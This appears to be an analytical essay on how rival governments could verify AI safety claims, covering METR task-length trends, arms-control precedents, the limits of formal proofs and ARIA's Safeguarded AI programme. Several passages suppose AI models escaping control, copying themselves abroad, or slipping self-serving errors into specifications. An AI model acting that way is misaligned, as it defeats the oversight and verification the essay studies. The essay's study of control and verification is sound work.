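The best public models can now complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tests. If progress continues at its current rate, that would rise to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by an inspection a year from now.

Task length can show how tight the timetable might be, though it doesn't measure danger directly. If a system would become dangerous once it could complete tasks ten times as long as it can today, W is 12 months. If interpreting the evidence then takes one month and agreeing on a response takes six, inspections have to be less than five months apart. If the dangerous level is only four times today's, W is 7.2 months and inspectors have to return about every six days. If it is three times today's, W is 5.7 months, and no timetable works unless the government can respond faster.

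Other measurements support the growth rate better than they support the starting point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That puts yearly growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would change the warning time by more than four months.

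The growth rate of the length of tasks AI can handle has also surprised people. *METR time horizons*, a post from early 2026, gave METR's old estimate as a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The post reported much faster growth since 2024 and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November 2026. If negotiators had used the old figure to choose yearly inspections, they would have prepared for task length to triple between visits, when it would have grown tenfold.

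Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations like these greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those that AI completed inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A rival may therefore have more time than METR's tests suggest. But a government can't safely plan on the slower figure without knowing whether escaping human control is more like a tidy test or a messy office job.

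Fast growth favours continuous checks over visits by inspectors. In the earlier example of a forbidden 90-day training run, a rival that saw each day's computing permits could question a suspicious one on the first day and have 89 days left to act. But if better algorithms cut the computing required to a tenth, the same chips would finish in nine days, and the remaining eight might not give the rival enough time to act.

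### Can a true certificate do harm?

Even when a narrow fact works as a stand-in for a broader claim, it may reassure people too much. Critics made this argument about arms control in the 1980s. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that treaties had not deterred Soviet violations and that the violations were often militarily significant. Its examples were the new SS-25 missile and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. It added that detecting a violation doesn't guarantee a response. The foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that the Soviet Union would have no incentive to comply unless the treaty included penalties.

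Hafemeister agrees that the radar clearly broke a treaty, but denies that it could have helped much in shooting down American missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* quotes an American general who told the Senate in 1985 that the Soviets had "complied with the large majority of the treaties". The two sides disagreed less about what the Soviet Union had built than about how much it mattered. A rival that received an AI certificate could have a similar argument at home if one ministry saw a small breach as harmless and another saw it as proof of bad faith.

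Nuclear safeguards offer a better example of false reassurance. Until the 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on material that governments had declared. Its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and reported no diversion. They discovered the scale of Iraq's secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Other governments had learned very little about the danger from accurate reports on the declared material. A proof certificate for a declared AI system might be even more misleading, because people could mistake mathematical certainty about that system for certainty about all of the country's AI.

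A certificate may also encourage the government that holds it to take more risks. Suppose a proved limit reduces each system's chance of a serious accident by 20%, and the government then feels safe enough to run twice as many systems. If the risks are small and independent, the total risk rises to about 1.6 times what it was (0.8 × 2). Running 25% more systems would be enough to cancel the benefit.

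The case for starting small also draws on nuclear safeguards. After the discoveries of the 1990s, the IAEA could build on the inspectors, measuring methods and agreements with governments it already had. In 1993 it began work on ways to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to a model agreement that gave it more information and access.

The two superpowers went through a similar change. In SALT I, in 1972, they would accept only monitoring by satellite, but in the INF Treaty of 1987 they agreed to let each other's inspectors into missile bases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) credits SALT I with setting the stage for the first reduction in nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty also gave the two sides practice in settling disputes. The Soviet Union moved missiles on their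 launchers nearly 200 times, which the treaty prohibited, but it had reported the moves to the United States. The Soviets changed their practice after the two sides discussed it in a joint commission.

Engineers from rival countries could begin the same way with a small AI system. They could prove a property of a counter, install the counter and try to defeat it. Both sides would learn which evidence the other accepts, and they could make their first mistakes on a system that doesn't matter much. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that AI verification research may be well suited to cooperation between rivals, though they warn that one side could hide a backdoor in anything the two build together.

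It is hard to know how much of the later success in arms control came from this kind of practice. Relations between Washington and Moscow improved greatly under Mikhail Gorbachev, and that may explain more of it than SALT does. The Biological Weapons Convention has produced no system of inspections in half a century, but it is weak evidence against starting with a limited task, because it never gave inspectors one.

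The choice of property affects which danger is greater. SALT's negotiators knew that counting silos didn't tell them the number of warheads, and later treaties could correct this. Two governments that began with a cap on computing could similarly keep looking for chips without counters and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They couldn't build on a robustness certificate in this way, because strengthening it would bring them no closer to knowing whether people could stop the AI.

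## Which gaps would better proof tools close, and which would remain?

Some obstacles to reassuring a rival come from slow or expensive proof tools, which AI is quickly improving, but others would remain even if the tools were perfect. We can tell them apart by imagining the practical limits removed one at a time.

### Perfect proofs, perfect measurements and open doors

Suppose both governments have a machine that instantly proves any statement that has a proof. A network with a trillion parameters would then be no harder to prove things about than one with 13,000. Either network, run on a real computer, performs a finite calculation on a finite number of possible inputs, so any precise claim about its outputs has either a proof or a counterexample. The proof might be too long for the other government to check, but that government could use its own machine to test the claim. To do so, it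 would need the network, which the state making the claim may refuse to hand over.

Even a perfect prover couldn't prove a false claim, so the verification competition cases that have counterexamples would still fail. Attackers still routinely get past the safeguards of modern AI systems, according to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the research agenda that Casper and Mindermann updated in 2026. If some prompt makes a model misbehave, a perfect prover can only help the model's owner find that out sooner.

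Suppose the governments could also learn the exact value of any quantity they named. The greenhouse's engineers would discover at once that the leak coefficient was 0.9, not 0.8. But they would still have to choose the right quantities to measure. Nobody had a reason to measure whether using one memory cell could change its neighbours until someone suspected that it could. Measurements can also go out of date, for example if the one operator who always answers the alarms resigns next month.

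Finally, if the verifier state's inspectors were allowed to enter any building in the other country at any time, and had perfect measurement, they could compare every chip with its design without destroying it and find every computer in the country. They still couldn't search a third country to which a model had copied itself, and they would need a rule for deciding which of the programs they found were relevant AI systems. Research can reduce how much access inspectors need, but the other country has to grant whatever access they still need.

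The questions that would remain after all three changes are conceptual. For example, an inspector could know everything about a country's AI systems and still not know whether to call them controlled if stopping them would force hospitals to close.

| Gap | What would close it | Kind | Could states settle it by agreement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Perfect proof | Technical | No | Every precise claim about a network's outputs has a proof or a counterexample |
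| Cost of writing proofs | Perfect proof | Technical | No | The machine replaces the people who write them |
| Fidelity of the world model | Perfect measurement, in part | Mixed | No | Instruments give exact values, but people have to think of what to measure |
| Tying the proof to the machine | Measurement and access | Technical, once the rival opens its doors | Only the access | Inspectors could compare every part with its design |
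| Undeclared systems | Measurement and access, in part | Mixed | The access, and what to declare | Inspectors could find every computer in the country, but not a copy abroad |
| Composition | Perfect proof, in part | Mixed | Only what the systems may not do together | The machine could analyse thousands of systems at once, but only the interactions that people had written down |
| The meaning of control | None of the three | Conceptual | Yes, with a working definition | Facts about a system don't settle how much dependence or persuasion is compatible with control |
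| Whose specification counts | None of the three | Conceptual | Yes, and in no other way | It is a choice about which risks to accept, so there is no fact to find |

Agreement between governments affects the last two rows differently. Two governments could write into a treaty that a system is under control if named officials can stop it within ten minutes, much as the SALT negotiators agreed to count silos. That would give inspectors something to check. But if both governments had overlooked gradual dependence, their agreement would reassure them without making either country safer. It would still settle whose specification counts, at least for the parties to it.

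A conceptual gap need not be permanent. Carey and Everitt precisely defined part of the idea of control, and others may improve on their definition, perhaps with AI's help, though they would need better ideas more than faster proofs.

### How quickly proofs are getting cheaper

By the time Ammann wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the success rate of AI systems on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems written for proof checkers, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI has since been applied to some of the longest proofs in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher's direction. A month later Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of agents directed by its staff had formalised the classification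 of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the agents' work exposed errors in it, most of them minor.

In both cases mathematicians had already found a proof for the agents to follow. Nobody has one for a large neural network. Training sets billions of numbers without making them easy to reason about, and there may be no proof short enough to write down. The work of writing proofs is therefore shrinking much faster than the difficulty caused by network size.

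Software is easier to verify than networks because engineers can design a program with its proof in mind. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, using AI on ordinary consumer subscriptions, built a complete system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The paper gives each layer a grade of verification to show how strong the evidence for it is. It concludes that at AI's speed, automatic checking makes development more productive instead of adding to its cost. But the developer was a specialist in formal methods, and the paper doesn't claim that others would get the same results.

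Companies are trying this too. Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Harmonic's AI agent Aristotle fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Another company, SF-Tensor, is formalising the low-level language of NVIDIA's chips so that engineers can prove that programs running on them are correct.

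Even if proving each line of code takes less work, the share of the world's software with proofs could fall. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann argues that people's ability to verify software has not kept up with AI's ability to write it. She cites a test in which an AI model rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, a job that might have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks.

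*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project to prove the correctness of the software that runs language models for many users at once. A fault in that software could cut off a service that businesses depend on or expose one customer's data to another. Large programs rarely have a clean specification, but this one does, because the model's weights and the preceding text determine what the software should compute next. A proof would show that the software carries out the model's calculation correctly, but the result could still be harmful advice.

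### Why a theorem has a fixed statement and a safety claim does not

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Fermat wrote it down in the 17th century, and nobody has needed to change it. A reader can learn what the 11-day proof establishes from one line and a few definitions. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is longer, because it lists 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, but mathematicians had agreed on the list before any AI started work.

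Mathematicians also wanted to know exactly what those statements mean. The tank's engineers want people to have a safe and reliable water supply, and x(t) ≤ 100 is only their first attempt to express that. A valve that never opens also satisfies it, so they also require that the tank never hold less than 10 litres. They can prove this if a program refills the tank to 100 litres at every step, whatever the network requests, and if people draw at most 90 litres between refills. In a drought, somebody will have to decide whose water to cut off to stay within that limit.

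The two revisions turned an engineering problem into a political one. The perfect proof machine could have settled each version instantly, but each revision began when someone noticed that the previous version left out something people cared about. The machine can't determine when the revisions should stop. A 2025 benchmark for "vericoding" avoided this difficulty by giving AI models a formal specification and asking them for a program and a proof that the program met it. A high score shows that AI can satisfy a specification, but not that the specification is the right one.

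### Can AI write the specification as well?

Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with proving, but *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes him objecting that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in building the model and writing the specification. If only a superintelligence could help with those steps, the help would come too late.

Ammann replies that ordinary AI assistants can help now. An assistant could draft part of a world model from an expert's instructions, suggest corrections, and look for consequences of a specification that would surprise the people who wrote it. She points to an AI system called WorldCoder as early evidence. Other systems could search the scientific literature for hypotheses to include. Such an assistant could probably have pointed out the closed valve and the drought in seconds, which would answer part of Dickson's objection.

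She doesn't want AI to do the whole job, because it could make mistakes or deliberately introduce errors that suit it. She wants people to be able to audit the finished model. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly says that somebody must be able to independently inspect any formal evidence that AI helps to produce.

Checking an AI's suggestions is much easier for proofs than for specifications. A checker can confirm an AI's suggestion that x ≤ 100 is an invariant of the tank, but if the AI suggests that x ≤ 100 is what "safe" means, the checker has nothing to compare it with. The engineers could write a more general definition of safety and check the suggestion against that, but then they would have to judge the general definition themselves.

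Moon and Varshney's list of what people must still trust after a proof of containment begins with the policy, then the rules that connect the model to the real program. Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving. If AI agents wrote a million lines of verified software, with one line of specification for every ten lines of code, people would have 100,000 lines of specification to read. A reviewer who reads 100 lines an hour would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

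Engineers can reduce how much people have to read by arranging the software in layers and proving that each layer provides what the one above it needs. The checker then compares the middle specifications with one another, so people only have to read the top specification and the assumptions at the bottom. If they delegate that reading, they have to trust whoever does it.

Rival governments would each use their own AI for this work. The prover state's AI might draft a specification with a loophole, and the verifier state's AI would search for it. If the first AI is much more capable, the verifier state could accept a specification that it doesn't fully understand. Simple specifications, such as a limit of one gigabyte a day, protect the weaker side because people can understand them without help from AI.

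### What experts concluded in 2025

Song and colleagues drew up their agenda with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, who met in Singapore in April 2025. They concluded that existing formal methods could not provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems, but they saw a use for proofs about code written by AI, the software around a model and measures to contain the model. Tegmark and Bengio, who helped to plan the document, and Dalrymple, who contributed to it, are not sceptics of formal methods.

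Bucknall and colleagues wrote in the same month that formal methods were "severely underdeveloped and inadequate" for language models, open-ended safety-critical situations, and complex agents that interact with people. Alessandro Abate, one of Bucknall's co-authors, leads a project on certifying AI agents, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

Their conclusion still holds for the models themselves. Each guaranteed bound that researchers have computed for a large language model covers only one prompt and a short reply. Proofs about the surrounding software have advanced further, as Moon and Varshney's verified framework shows, and Song and colleagues expected proofs to be useful there.

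*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a field-wide agenda published in July, reaches a similar conclusion. It ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and predicts that AI coding agents will make such verification practical for much more of the infrastructure around AI. But it also says that proofs can secure only what people can define formally.

### How ARIA changed its plans

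The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government's funder of ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", which check what an AI proposes before it takes effect.

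In 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to train specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general-purpose AI would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the competition into building better tools for modelling and proof. This is good evidence that the technical gaps are closing, because ARIA had been ready to fund progress that it now expected to happen without its money.

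ARIA then dropped a second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme had meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to open access through a chat window, but developers provided that access without waiting for one.

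The third change matters most to rival states. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, and agreement on how to use it safely looked further away. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

Much of the programme's output so far is groundwork. Its theorists are defining formal languages for world models, specifications and certificates, and several of their projects have finished. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

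In 2025 Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids and air traffic control now rely. It would do a similar job to the data-centre gateway, and a rival might be able to check it. There is some evidence that such software can withstand attack. Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 held up in an earlier American military programme when testers made sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter carrying a crew.

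ARIA is also funding research on who should choose the specifications. Ammann mentions the possibility of using mathematical solutions to bargaining problems. In John Nash's classic solution, the parties choose the option that maximises the product of what each would gain compared with having no agreement. Suppose two governments are negotiating a daily limit, L, of between 0 and 10 gigabytes on data leaving a data centre. If the prover state gains L and the verifier state gains 10 − L, the product L(10 − L) is largest when L is 5.

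If the prover state claims that the data centre is useless with less than 4 gigabytes a day, the state's gain becomes L − 4 and the best limit rises to 7 gigabytes a day. With perfect measurement and full access, the verifier state could find out whether the data centre needs the 4 gigabytes. It would still have to persuade the prover state that multiplying their gains is a fair way to choose the limit.
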